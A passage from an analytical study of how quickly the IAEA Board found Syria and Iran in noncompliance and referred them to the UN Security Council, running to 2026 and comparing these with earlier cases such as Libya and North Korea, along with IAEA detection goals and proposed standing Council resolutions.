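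Russia told the Board before the vote that Syria might have done something wrong, but that the Council need not deal with it because the site "no longer exists and therefore poses no threat". This argument does not undermine the finding of noncompliance, which concerns whether a state kept its agreement, not whether the danger persists. The Board had already found Libya and Romania in noncompliance for conduct that was over. The argument had more force against action by the Council, which exists to deal with threats to peace. Hibbs notes that even some supporters of the resolution had trouble with the American claim that a destroyed building threatened world peace. The resolution's sponsors relied on Syria's concealment instead. In the preamble, the Board linked its concern for international security to Syria's history of concealment, the particles, Syria's purchases and "the resulting absence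 of confidence" that the programme was peaceful.

The UN Secretary-General sent the resolution and Amano's report to the Council a week after the vote, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 16 June 2011 from the Secretary-General* (2011). In July the Council discussed the case behind closed doors and decided nothing. Hibbs had predicted this, since Russia and China had both voted against the referral. He attributed Russia's vote to its good relations with Assad and its anger over NATO's ongoing intervention in Libya. The Council was soon divided over Syria's civil war, which was more urgent.

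### What inspectors found after Assad

In February 2012 Syria told the IAEA it would send a detailed answer later, citing the security situation. By August 2023 it had not sent one, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2024). Islamic State held the area around Dair Alzour for part of that time. In September 2014 Russia asked the Board to take Syria off its agenda, and the states that had voted for the referral defeated the proposal.

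Syria began to give inspectors more access while Assad was still in power. Rafael Grossi, Director General since 2019, met him in Damascus on 19 March 2024, and that June Syria let inspectors visit and take samples at two of the three related places. (Davenport (2026) writes in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* that they also went to the reactor site, but the IAEA's August 2024 report mentions only the related places.) Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In June 2025 the new president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, promised unrestricted access.

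The largest discovery came when Syria told the IAEA, in a letter of 17 July 2026, about a site the agency had not known of and invited it to inspect. Grossi went there in August and said his team had to knock down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the hidden material, according to Antena 3's *Regimul Assad construia în Siria un reactor nuclear*, a Romanian account based on the Associated Press. Inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, and installed cameras. Natural uranium metal cannot be used directly in a bomb, but it is the fuel for a plutonium-producing reactor of the Yongbyon type.

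On 29 August inspectors returned to Dair Alzour, where excavation had uncovered cooling systems "consistent with" those of a reactor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). The IAEA also found that one of the three related sites had handled uranium conversion or fuel production, another had stored construction materials, and the third had stored materials and was to have a role in reprocessing. Murphy's *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026) reports that the IAEA concluded the former government had failed to declare the reactor, a fuel plant, a fuel store and nuclear material.

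The Board's 2011 judgement was right, but the breach was larger than the Board knew. Its resolution cited only the undeclared reactor and the missing design information. Syria still had the fuel, so Russia was wrong to claim that nothing remained to worry about. The Board could not have known that Syria had it, but it could have asked where the fuel for a nearly finished reactor was to come from. Newsbeast's *Ο μη δηλωμένος αντιδραστήρας από την εποχή του Μπασάρ αλ Άσαντ* (2026), a Greek agency report, recounts Grossi's statement in September 2026 that only the fuel remained to be loaded when Israel attacked.

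That timing makes it hard to know what the IAEA could have achieved if Israel and the United States had shared their suspicions in 2006 or early 2007. With the building still standing, one visit could have settled a question that took the Secretariat three years to answer, and refusing that visit would have looked much worse than Syria's later refusals. But Syria would have had warning. If the IAEA had needed even half as long as it did after 2008, Syria could have loaded the fuel and started the reactor before the Board voted.

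On 9 September 2026 the Board adopted by consensus a resolution from Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia that ended the case, 5,571 days after the finding. The resolution "terminated" the provisions of 2011 and encouraged Syria to continue the excavation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* reported that the IAEA still called the bombed building "very likely" a reactor, although it now listed the reactor without qualification among the facilities Syria should have declared.

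Syria intends to keep the uranium, under IAEA surveillance. It had not yet brought an Additional Protocol into force when Britain's representative, Farrey, urged it to do so and asked for further reports on where the uranium came from (*Syria*, 2026). Grossi said he had no mandate to investigate a North Korean connection.

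## Iran, 2018 to 2026

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the second time on 9 September 2026, the day it closed the Syrian case. It had found Iran in noncompliance 454 days earlier, on 12 June 2025, over uranium traces that inspectors first detected in 2019. In Iran's first case, the Board took 133 days to go from finding noncompliance to reporting it. Between the second finding and the report, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and the IAEA lost track of a stock of uranium close to weapons grade. UN sanctions on Iran also returned through snapback, a procedure that did not involve the Board.

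### Uranium at places Iran had not declared

In 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its uranium enrichment in exchange for the lifting of the sanctions imposed after the first Iranian case. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, and in December 2015 the Board closed its inquiry into Iran's past work. President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits the following year.

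The new safeguards case grew out of the old one. In September 2018 Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran was hiding nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse at Turquzabad, in Tehran. Inspectors took samples there early in 2019 and found uranium particles "of anthropogenic origin", meaning people had processed the uranium. Iran had declared no nuclear work at the site.

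The Secretariat eventually concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian, the last of which Iran had razed during the first case. The Board's resolution of 12 June 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), summarised these conclusions. The three sites had belonged to a secret, organised programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had then kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018, before moving it elsewhere.

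The samples could show that uranium had been at a site, but not where it had gone. Only Iran could tell the IAEA that, and it maintained that it had declared everything.

### Five resolutions before the finding

Iran at first refused to let inspectors into two of the suspected places. On 19 June 2020 the Board called on it to cooperate, and inspectors got into both that August and September. Four more resolutions, in June and November of both 2022 and 2024, had less effect, and Iran still gave no explanation that the Secretariat found technically credible. The Board took 1,819 days to get from its first resolution to a finding against Iran, compared with 35 days from its first demand for access to a finding against North Korea in 1993.

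One reason was that Iran kept agreeing to talk. It issued a joint statement with the IAEA on 4 March 2023 and received senior IAEA officials in Tehran in April 2025, and each time, governors had a reason to wait for the next report. Several governments also spent 2021 and 2022 trying to revive the nuclear deal, and a finding might have disrupted that effort.

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment. He delivered it 191 days later, on 31 May 2025. Besides the three sites, it covered Iran's undeclared uranium metal experiments at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000. Some of that uranium was still unaccounted for, and Grossi could not tell whether Iran had used it up, mixed it with declared stock or kept it outside safeguards.

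### The finding of 12 June 2025

The Board voted twelve days after receiving the report. According to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025), 19 members supported the resolution, which the United States, Britain, France and Germany had drafted. China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 members abstained.

The Board used all three legal grounds it had for going to the Council. It found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 were noncompliance under Article XII.C of the Statute. It also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, which is the test in paragraph 19 of the model agreement, and that because Grossi could not give assurance about the programme, there were questions for the Council under Article III.B.4. The Board's case was firmer than it had been on Syria, since governors only had to judge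 whether Iran had answered questions.

As in 2005, the Board put off deciding "the timing and content" of its report to the Council. It also declared support for the talks then under way between the United States and Iran.

The IAEA counts Iran's failures from 2019, which puts the time to finding between 1,990 and 2,354 days. The four sponsors later said the concerns were more than six years old in June 2025, which would put the time to finding at 2,192 days or more. Even the shortest of these times is far longer than Syria's 1,141 days.

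The finding dates from 12 June 2025. The resolution carries that date, and in June 2026 the Board recalled the finding as an existing one. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, Reuters, 2026) gives the same date, and *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026) gives June 2025. Arms Control Today (October 2026) mistakenly places the finding in June 2026, which would cut the time to referral to 91 days.

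### The attack the next day

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three facilities on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its verification work when the attacks began and had withdrawn all its inspectors for safety reasons by the end of the month. This chronology comes from Grossi's report of 13 November 2026, published in Persian by the Iranian news site Tabnak.

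On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. According to IAEA (2025), the law allowed cooperation to resume only when Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. Ten days later Grossi wrote to the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about restoring normal work. On 9 September the two men signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would restart.

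The attack left the IAEA with a more urgent problem than the one the Board had just voted on, because nobody outside Iran could say how much of the country's highly enriched uranium had survived. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent before the bombing. Weapons grade is about 90 per cent, and Murphy reports that the stock would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. Iran had declared this uranium, and inspectors had been checking it. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but the IAEA believed that more than 200 kilograms of the stock remained at one site.

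The finding came too late to prevent any of this. Even a same-day referral would have reached the Council only hours before the bombing. Earlier action might have mattered more, but there is no evidence that Israel would have held off while the Council considered the case.

### How snapback works

Iran's opponents had a faster route to sanctions than going through the IAEA's Board. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions in 2015, Iran's critics feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them. Resolution 2231 therefore provided that if a party to the nuclear deal complained, the sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that.

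1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is a significant failure to carry out the deal. This starts a 30-day clock.
2. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on the resolution before the 30 days are up, under its usual voting rules.
4. If the Council does not adopt it, the six earlier resolutions on Iran apply again at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

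The complaining state does not have to prove its case to the Council, and the IAEA does not have to find noncompliance. The mechanism was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect.

Only a participant in the 2015 nuclear deal could start the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions. The United States tried in August 2020, but most Council members held that it had given up that right by leaving the deal, and the attempt failed.

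France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) notified the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes. Russia and China then proposed postponing the deadline to 18 April 2026 to leave time for diplomacy. The Council rejected this on 26 September, with nine members against, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The old resolutions, which require Iran to suspend all enrichment, applied again from 28 September.

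| Route | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapback | E3 notification, 28 August 2025 | Sanctions return, midnight at the end of 27 September 2025 | 30 |
| Board and Council, first Iranian case | Referral, 4 February 2006 | First sanctions, 23 December 2006 | 322 |
| Board, second Iranian case | Finding, 12 June 2025 | Referral, 9 September 2026 | 454 |

Snapback restored the sanctions 108 days after the Board's finding and 346 days before its referral. It was fast because the Council had agreed on the penalties years earlier and nobody could reopen them. But the 30 days don't include the time the E3 took to decide to use it. Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, and the E3 acted only 51 days before the mechanism expired. The deadline probably pushed them to act as much as anything Iran did that summer.

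Restoring the sanctions in law did not restore the means of enforcing them. The Council's sanctions committee on Iran was formally re-established, but a year later it had no chair or panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Russia and China dispute that the sanctions exist at all, and the 30-day process that allows sanctions to return despite their vetoes does not compel them to cooperate with enforcement.

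### Why the Board waited

When the four sponsors introduced the referral resolution, they said that the Board had put off its report at each meeting to give Iran time "to choose a different path" (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

In September 2025, the Cairo agreement had just been signed and the E3's snapback deadline was approaching. At the November meeting, the sponsors focused on the missing uranium instead. The IAEA Board's resolution of 20 November, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), asked Grossi to report on Iran's stocks and centrifuges before every regular meeting and to send the same reports to the Security Council. It did not mention a referral. The vote was 19 to three with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status*.

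Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement that day. Davenport (2025) attributes the cancellation to the resolution, which suggests that even a measure short of referral had a downside for the Board. Iran's war with the United States and Israel resumed on 28 February 2026, and when the Board met in March, the sponsors again did not pursue the matter.

On 10 June 2026 the Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution telling Iran to account for its nuclear material and give inspectors access. It again put off the referral, saying only that it would "stand ready to take further action". The United States and Iran were negotiating at the time, and Reuters warned in *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (Dawn, 2026) that even this resolution could complicate the talks. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said the two governments signed a memorandum in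 Islamabad a week later, and that the United States broke it three weeks after that by resuming its attacks.

The sponsors' explanation for their patience omits some likely reasons. After September 2025 a referral could not bring back sanctions that had already returned, and Russia and China could veto new ones. From November, the Council was receiving Grossi's reports without a referral. The threat of a referral was also more useful to the negotiators than a referral itself, as it had been when the Europeans signed the Paris Agreement in 2004.

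Waiting produced fewer concessions than it had in the first case, and the main one, the Cairo agreement, lasted 72 days. But much of the difference was due to the bombing, because Iran had little reason to open damaged sites to inspectors while one of the governments asking it to do so was still attacking it.

### The referral of 9 September 2026

Grossi reported on 1 September that Iran had given the IAEA no information about its declared plants and nuclear material. The four sponsors and 13 other states then proposed the referral. The resolution passed by 23 votes to three, with China, Russia and Niger against and eight abstentions. The Associated Press reported that one member could not vote because it was behind on its payments.

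| Board vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025: finding | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025: demand for reports on the stock | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026: demand for access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026: referral | 23 | 3 | 8 |

The sponsors had gained four votes since the finding. Some Board seats had passed to other countries by then, so the increase does not prove that any government changed its position.

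The Board asked Grossi to send the new resolution, the resolutions of June 2025 and June 2026, and his latest report to the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. It also called on Iran to enter talks without preconditions. The referral imposed no sanctions, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

### The legal dispute

In his speech to the Board that day, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) argued that the referral was unlawful. He said that Article XII.C requires credible and verifiable evidence of a breach, and that Grossi had never reported any diversion of nuclear material. He also pointed out that the Board had closed the file on Iran's past work in 2015.

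Neither argument is strong. Diversion is only one kind of noncompliance under Article XII.C, and the Board had found Libya and North Korea in noncompliance without establishing any diversion. The 2015 decision could not have settled questions raised by samples taken in 2019, or excused Iran from answering them.

Najafi's best argument was that the war had left Iran unable to carry out its obligations, and that Iran had not suspended them. He cited Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a state may suspend a treaty obligation if events make it impossible to perform or fundamentally change the circumstances. He said no country could admit inspectors to sites under attack, and that the IAEA had itself withdrawn its inspectors because Iran was unsafe.

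The argument explains why inspectors could not visit a bombed plant in June 2025, but not why Iran withheld information, since it could have sent the IAEA a list of its nuclear material without admitting anyone. Grossi also told the Security Council in October that Iran was withholding access to facilities that had not been attacked, except the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Najafi's claim that Iran had suspended nothing is hard to reconcile with the law its president signed in July 2025. Iran may well fear that telling the IAEA where the uranium is would help its enemies bomb it, because the IAEA's reports go to the United States. That fear is an understandable reason for secrecy, but it did not make reporting impossible.

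The war also has little bearing on the finding that the Board was sending to the Security Council. The Board made that finding the day before the bombing began, based on Iran's conduct since 2019.

China and Russia supported Iran in *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG* (2026), published by Iran's mission in Vienna. The three governments argued that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, that the E3's use of snapback was "null and void", and that the referral had no legal basis. They called the June 2025 finding politically motivated and said it had "paved the way" for the attacks on Iran.

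Iran disputes that the E3 were entitled to use snapback. If they were, the old resolutions came back three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire, and its expiry could not end them. Either way, the Board's duty to report noncompliance comes from the IAEA Statute and does not depend on Resolution 2231. Israel can hardly have prepared an air campaign in the one day between the Board's vote finding noncompliance and the attack, so the vote did not cause the attack, though it may have made it easier to defend in public.

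Britain's representative replied for the four sponsors in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (Farrey, 2026). She said that the referral was a mandatory step the Board had postponed to give Iran more chances, and that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. She added that, according to the IAEA, no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept inspectors out. Iran had not told the IAEA the exact location of its fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan.

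The Western governments' strongest argument concerns the missing information, and their weakest concerns access. A site with no radiation hazard can still be a target, and the United States, one of the four governments Farrey spoke for, had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that same week. The sponsors' claim that reporting was mandatory is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 resolution they drafted, which postponed reporting.

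### The Council and the Board after the referral

The Security Council discussed Iran on 10 September, the day after the vote. Britain asked it to appoint a chair and experts for the sanctions committee. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, answered that Moscow would not allow sanctions to return "under any circumstances".

Grossi briefed the Council on 27 October, 48 days after the referral. Russia and China tried to stop the meeting by voting against its agenda, but the Council adopted it by 11 votes to two, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). They could not veto the agenda because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Grossi asked Iran to let inspectors verify its uranium. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reported that the referral was seen as largely symbolic.

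Iran did not rule out inspections. Its president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said on 24 September that it would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. By November it was telling the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). In his report of 13 November, Grossi proposed "incremental steps" that would let inspectors return gradually. The only inspection he could record for the previous quarter was a visit to Bushehr from 12 to 15 September. (JNS describes it as the only visit since the June 2025 attacks, but Arms Control Today reports periodic access to undamaged sites.)

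The Board met again the following week, and on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and urged it to admit inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). That was 71 days after the referral, and the Council is not known to have adopted any resolution in response by then.

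## What made some cases fast and others slow

The Board took 82 days to find Libya in noncompliance and at least 1,990 days to reach its second finding against Iran. Its voting rules were the same both times, so they cannot explain the difference. Times in the table below are in days, and the Council's times run from the referral.

| Case | Time to finding | Time to referral | Council time | First sanctions | What the Council did |
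|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–2006 | 311 | 0 | 40 | 4,944 | Called for compliance without a deadline; imposed sanctions after a nuclear test |
| Libya, 2003–04 | 82 | 0 | No resolution | None | President's statement praising Libya, after 43 days |
| Iran, 2003–06 | 946 | 133 | 177 | 322 | Demanded a halt to enrichment, then imposed sanctions |
| Syria, 2008–11 | 1,141 | 0 | No resolution | None | Discussed the case in private and decided nothing |
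| Iran, 2019–26 | 1,990 to 2,354 | 454 | No known resolution by 19 November 2026 | Old sanctions returned 346 days before the referral, through snapback | Discussed the case in September and October 2026 |

Iraq, where the Board took 20 days, does not belong in the comparison because the Security Council had ordered the inspections itself and already imposed sanctions.

Most of the time passed before the Director General sent the Board the report on which it based its finding. Once it had that report, the Board voted within one day on North Korea, 12 days on Iran in 2025, 16 on Syria and 19 on Libya. The only much longer wait was in the first Iranian case, where the Board took 684 days.

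The Board's reluctance may still explain some of the earlier delay, because the Director General considers it when deciding what to report. Findlay describes how informal briefings let the Director General learn whether governors would accept a formal conclusion, since a charge that the Board rejected would badly damage the Secretariat. The Director General also has an incentive to avoid a referral to the Security Council, because afterward the Board and the Council both ask for more reports and inspections, often without paying for them.

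### Confession, access and evidence

| Possible cause | North Korea (311 days) | Libya (82) | Iran, first case (946) | Syria (1,141) | Iran, second case (1,990 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state admitted the breach | No | Yes | In part | No | No |
| It let inspectors into the places in dispute | No | Yes | After delays | One place of four, once | After delays |
| IAEA samples contradicted its account | Yes | On one point | Yes | Yes | Yes |
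| Other governments' intelligence pointed to the sites | Yes | Not shared with the IAEA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It did something alarming shortly before the finding | Gave notice of leaving the treaty | No | Resumed uranium conversion | No | No |
| Leading governments were bargaining with it | Not over the finding | Bargain already made | For most of the period | Possibly | For much of the period |

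Confession seems to have saved time only when the state was also willing to accept a finding against it. Libya confessed and did not contest the finding, and the Board acted quickly. Romania, which had asked for its own breach to be exposed, received a finding in about seven weeks. Iran's admissions in 2003 did not bring the same quick action. Iran mostly admitted what others had already found, and it campaigned against a finding. South Korea also confessed, but it successfully lobbied against a finding.

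Access does not explain the differences either. North Korea and Syria both kept inspectors out, yet Syria's case took more than three times as long. The IAEA had formally requested a special inspection only in North Korea, which made North Korea's refusal much harder to dispute. Goldschmidt argued that in November 2008 the Board should have given Syria 30 days to open all the relevant places to inspectors and, if Syria did not, asked the Director General for a special inspection. The Board made its finding 932 days after the first written report, which was issued that November, so even a slow version of this plan could have saved a year or more if enough governors had supported it.

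Heinonen notes in a paper for UNIDIR that the IAEA has used special inspections successfully in only one of the eight cases, Romania's, and at Romania's own request. He thinks the threshold for requesting one may have become too high because the IAEA so rarely does it. A formal demand for access also does not always lead to a finding. In June 2020 the Board called on Iran to admit inspectors to two places, and Iran did so within about three months. The governors then argued over Iran's explanations, which are much easier to dispute than a refusal to admit inspectors.

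The kind of evidence mattered less than one might expect, since the IAEA had samples that contradicted the state's account in all three slow cases. In North Korea, the samples conflicted with a detailed declaration that inspectors could check line by line. In Syria and the second Iranian case, the samples came from undeclared sites, where only the state could explain them. Outside intelligence told inspectors where to look, but governments that distrusted the source could dismiss the case. Heinonen writes that no member state openly challenged the Secretariat's technical findings. That overstates the agreement over Syria, where many Non-Aligned governments said that "very likely" was not good enough.

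### Alarming acts, votes and bargains

An alarming act by a state can prompt the Board to vote. The Board found North Korea in noncompliance 20 days after it gave notice of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and found Iran in noncompliance 47 days after it resumed uranium conversion in 2005. The Board referred Iran to the Council 25 days after Iran took steps to resume enrichment in January 2006. But after Iran began exceeding the limits of the nuclear deal in 2019, the Board took about six years to find it in noncompliance again. Such acts seem to matter most when they break a promise that other governments were relying on, as Iran's did in 2005.

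The Board has become more divided. Findlay charts a steady fall in the votes for a finding, from 31 against Iraq to 28 against North Korea, 22 against Iran in 2005 and 17 against Syria. The second finding against Iran received 19. Sponsors of a resolution need time to win over doubters, and in 2005 the Europeans gave up an immediate referral to do so. However, a finding needs only a majority of the members voting, and no more than six have ever voted against one. A determined group of governments could probably have won several of these votes earlier by a narrower margin. Findlay notes that governors also consider, among other things, whether the accused state is an ally and whether the Council would act on the case.

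The Board's quarterly meetings determined how fast a case moved only when governors were willing to wait. The Director General sent the Board 11 written reports on Syria between November 2008 and May 2011, an average of one every 92 days, or almost exactly one for each regular meeting. When governors wanted to move faster, they met between regular sessions, as they did over North Korea in 1993 and Iran in February 2006. Waiting for the next regular meeting can delay a case by up to three months at any one step, but it cannot explain a delay of several years.

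Bargaining between the state and leading members of the Board comes closest to separating the slow cases from the fast ones. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran for most of the first Iran case. According to Goldschmidt, the Board did not report Iran in November 2003 mainly because Iran had made promises to the three governments, which it confirmed to the IAEA on the day of ElBaradei's damning report. During the second Iran case, several governments spent 2021 and 2022 trying to revive the nuclear deal. Libya had finished bargaining before the Board met, and no government had made a deal with North Korea that depended on the Board's vote.

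Even this explanation has exceptions. The Board made its second finding against Iran while the United States and Iran were in talks. For Syria, the evidence of bargaining is little more than ElBaradei's suspicion that Western governments wanted to draw Assad away from Iran.

### What the five cases leave out

Five cases are too few to separate causes that occur together. Iran accounts for two of the three slow cases, so a feature unique to Iran, such as the size of its programme, would look like a general cause of delay. Except for Libya's, later cases also took longer, so anything that changed over that time, such as the loss of trust in American intelligence after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, would fit about as well as bargaining does. Governments bargain with a state because it has something to trade, so the bargaining and the delay may both result from how advanced its programme is.

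The starting dates are uncertain too. Findlay reports that Heinonen and John Carlson, an Australian safeguards expert, say inspectors picked up early signs of possible Iranian noncompliance that ElBaradei did not consider serious or convincing enough to report. If those signs counted as evidence, Iran's first case would have taken longer than 946 days.

The sample also includes only breaches that came to light and ended in a finding, and nobody knows how many others went undetected. In the 1970s and 1980s North Korea broke an older agreement that covered only particular items, and according to UNIDIR the IAEA learned of this only when it investigated the newer declarations in 1993. Heinonen credits ordinary inspection and analysis with uncovering only two of the eight cases that reached the Board, those of North Korea and Egypt. The other states either reported themselves or came under suspicion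 because of outside information.

Cases resolved without a Board finding are also missing. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the IAEA could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. Both governments agreed to extra safeguards, and nine months later he reported significant progress. The Board made no finding, and the IAEA's annual report did not name either country.

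Such cases may be common. Findlay describes a running list of discrepancies that the head of safeguards sends to the Director General every month. Most are minor, such as equipment breakdowns, but outsiders cannot check how the rest ended. In 2013 one unnamed state refused inspectors access until the IAEA held high-level consultations with it. If such pressure usually works within weeks, the five cases are the ones where it failed, and the IAEA is normally much faster. But the Secretariat may sometimes give up, as it arguably did with South Korea's laser laboratory, in which case the true record is worse than the table suggests.

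### A quick referral and a slow Council

Referring a case quickly did not make the Council act quickly. The Board referred both North Korea and Syria on the day of the finding, but the Council took more than thirteen years to impose sanctions on North Korea and never adopted a resolution on Syria. In the first Iranian case, the Board took 133 days to refer, and the Council imposed sanctions 455 days after the finding, the shortest interval of the five cases.

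The votes of Russia and China on the Board predict the Council's behaviour much better than the speed of the referral does. Both voted to refer Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions within the year. China voted against the finding on North Korea in 1993, and both countries voted against the findings on Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2025 and against Iran's referral in 2026. None of these referrals led to new Council penalties within the next few years, or in the latest case so far. This is unsurprising, because governments seldom take different positions on the Board and the Council.

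The first Iranian case therefore gives some support for delaying a referral to win over Russia and China. The second does not, because the Board waited 454 days and both countries still voted against the referral.

### The IAEA's own deadlines

The IAEA's standard for how quickly it should detect a diversion is in paragraph 28 of its model safeguards agreement, which calls for the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material. The paragraph also aims to deter diversion through the risk of early detection.

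A significant quantity is roughly enough material for one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a uranium bomb. Heinonen's paper for UNIDIR takes these figures from the IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary. Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent would contain up to about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. According to Findlay, the IAEA set these amounts in the late 1970s and the Board accepted them provisionally. They had not changed by 2015, although some critics think they are too high.

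What counts as timely depends on the conversion time, the minimum time a state would need to turn diverted material into a bomb. Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, gives these figures:

| Diverted material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium still inside spent reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
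| Low-enriched uranium | About a year |

The IAEA used the conversion times to decide how often inspectors should visit. Its Secretariat describes the resulting goals as a guide for planning inspections rather than a rigid requirement.

A goal set this way leaves governments no time to respond. If inspectors discover missing plutonium on the tenth day, they have met a ten-day goal, but the state may already have a bomb. The Board only starts its work then, and it has never made a finding within ten days of the first evidence. Even Libya's 82 days would have been too long for plutonium or highly enriched uranium, though not for low-enriched uranium. The two Iranian cases and the Syrian case took longer than the conversion time for any material on the list.

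The comparison is too harsh for these cases, because none of the findings rested on proof that a state had diverted a bomb's worth of declared material. But it applies to Iran's highly enriched uranium, which inspectors have been unable to verify since June 2025. Iran would need more than ten days because it would first have to enrich that uranium further, but the Board took 454 days from finding to referral.

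The goals also did little to reveal the actual breaches, because they set how often inspectors check material that a state has declared. Roberts writes that in the four most prominent cases the IAEA appeared to meet its goals while the states broke the rules, and that it detected only North Korea's violation. He also says the IAEA rarely met its goals overall, but outsiders cannot easily check this because the agency publishes little of the data.

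Even in North Korea, inspectors had to act on a finding below their own threshold. Findlay reports that they first found a mismatch of 60 grams, less than the 100 grams that technically counts as a discrepancy and under one per cent of a significant quantity of plutonium. Heinonen wanted to tell the Director General anyway, because he suspected that there was more and North Korea had been evasive. The safeguards staff debated at length before telling him.

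### A standing Council resolution

Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council settle the consequences of noncompliance in advance by adopting binding resolutions that would apply to any state the Board found in noncompliance. One would require such a state to suspend its most sensitive work, above all enrichment and reprocessing, if it did not cooperate "fully and proactively" with the IAEA. The suspension would last until the state had resolved the matter. Under another, if a state announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty after a finding, the Council would treat the announcement as a threat to international peace, and the state would have to give up the material and equipment it had received under safeguards.

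Goldschmidt (2008), in *IAEA Safeguards*, paired a standing resolution with a model "Temporary Complementary Protocol", meant to address the limits on the IAEA's verification powers in an uncooperative, noncompliant state. The scheme is attractive because governments would agree on the penalty before they knew which state would face it, when none of them had a particular ally to protect.

Under the suspension rule, Iran would have had to stop enrichment from 24 September 2005, 310 days before the Council first demanded it. In 1993 North Korea would have faced a binding order to stop reprocessing instead of a request, though it later defied binding orders as well. The rule would have had little effect on Syria, which had no known enrichment or reprocessing to suspend, and none on Libya, which was cooperating. The withdrawal rule would not have covered North Korea's notice of March 1993, because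 the notice came 20 days before the finding.

A standing resolution cannot shorten the time it takes to reach a finding of noncompliance, which accounted for most of the delay in the slow cases, and it might lengthen it. In 2005 the Europeans gained votes for a finding by removing its immediate consequence. If a finding had automatically required Iran to stop enriching uranium, it would probably have lost some of those votes. Somebody would also have to decide whether the state was cooperating fully, and governments could argue about that for as long as they argue about noncompliance. Snapback also relied on a penalty agreed in advance, and the Europeans still put off using it until it had almost expired.

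The Council would also have to pass such a resolution, with the agreement of all five permanent members. Russia and China now dispute that snapback restored any sanctions, and they are unlikely to approve a wider version of it. More generally, according to Findlay, governments dislike writing down the consequences of a breach because the rules might one day apply to them.

### Attempts to define noncompliance

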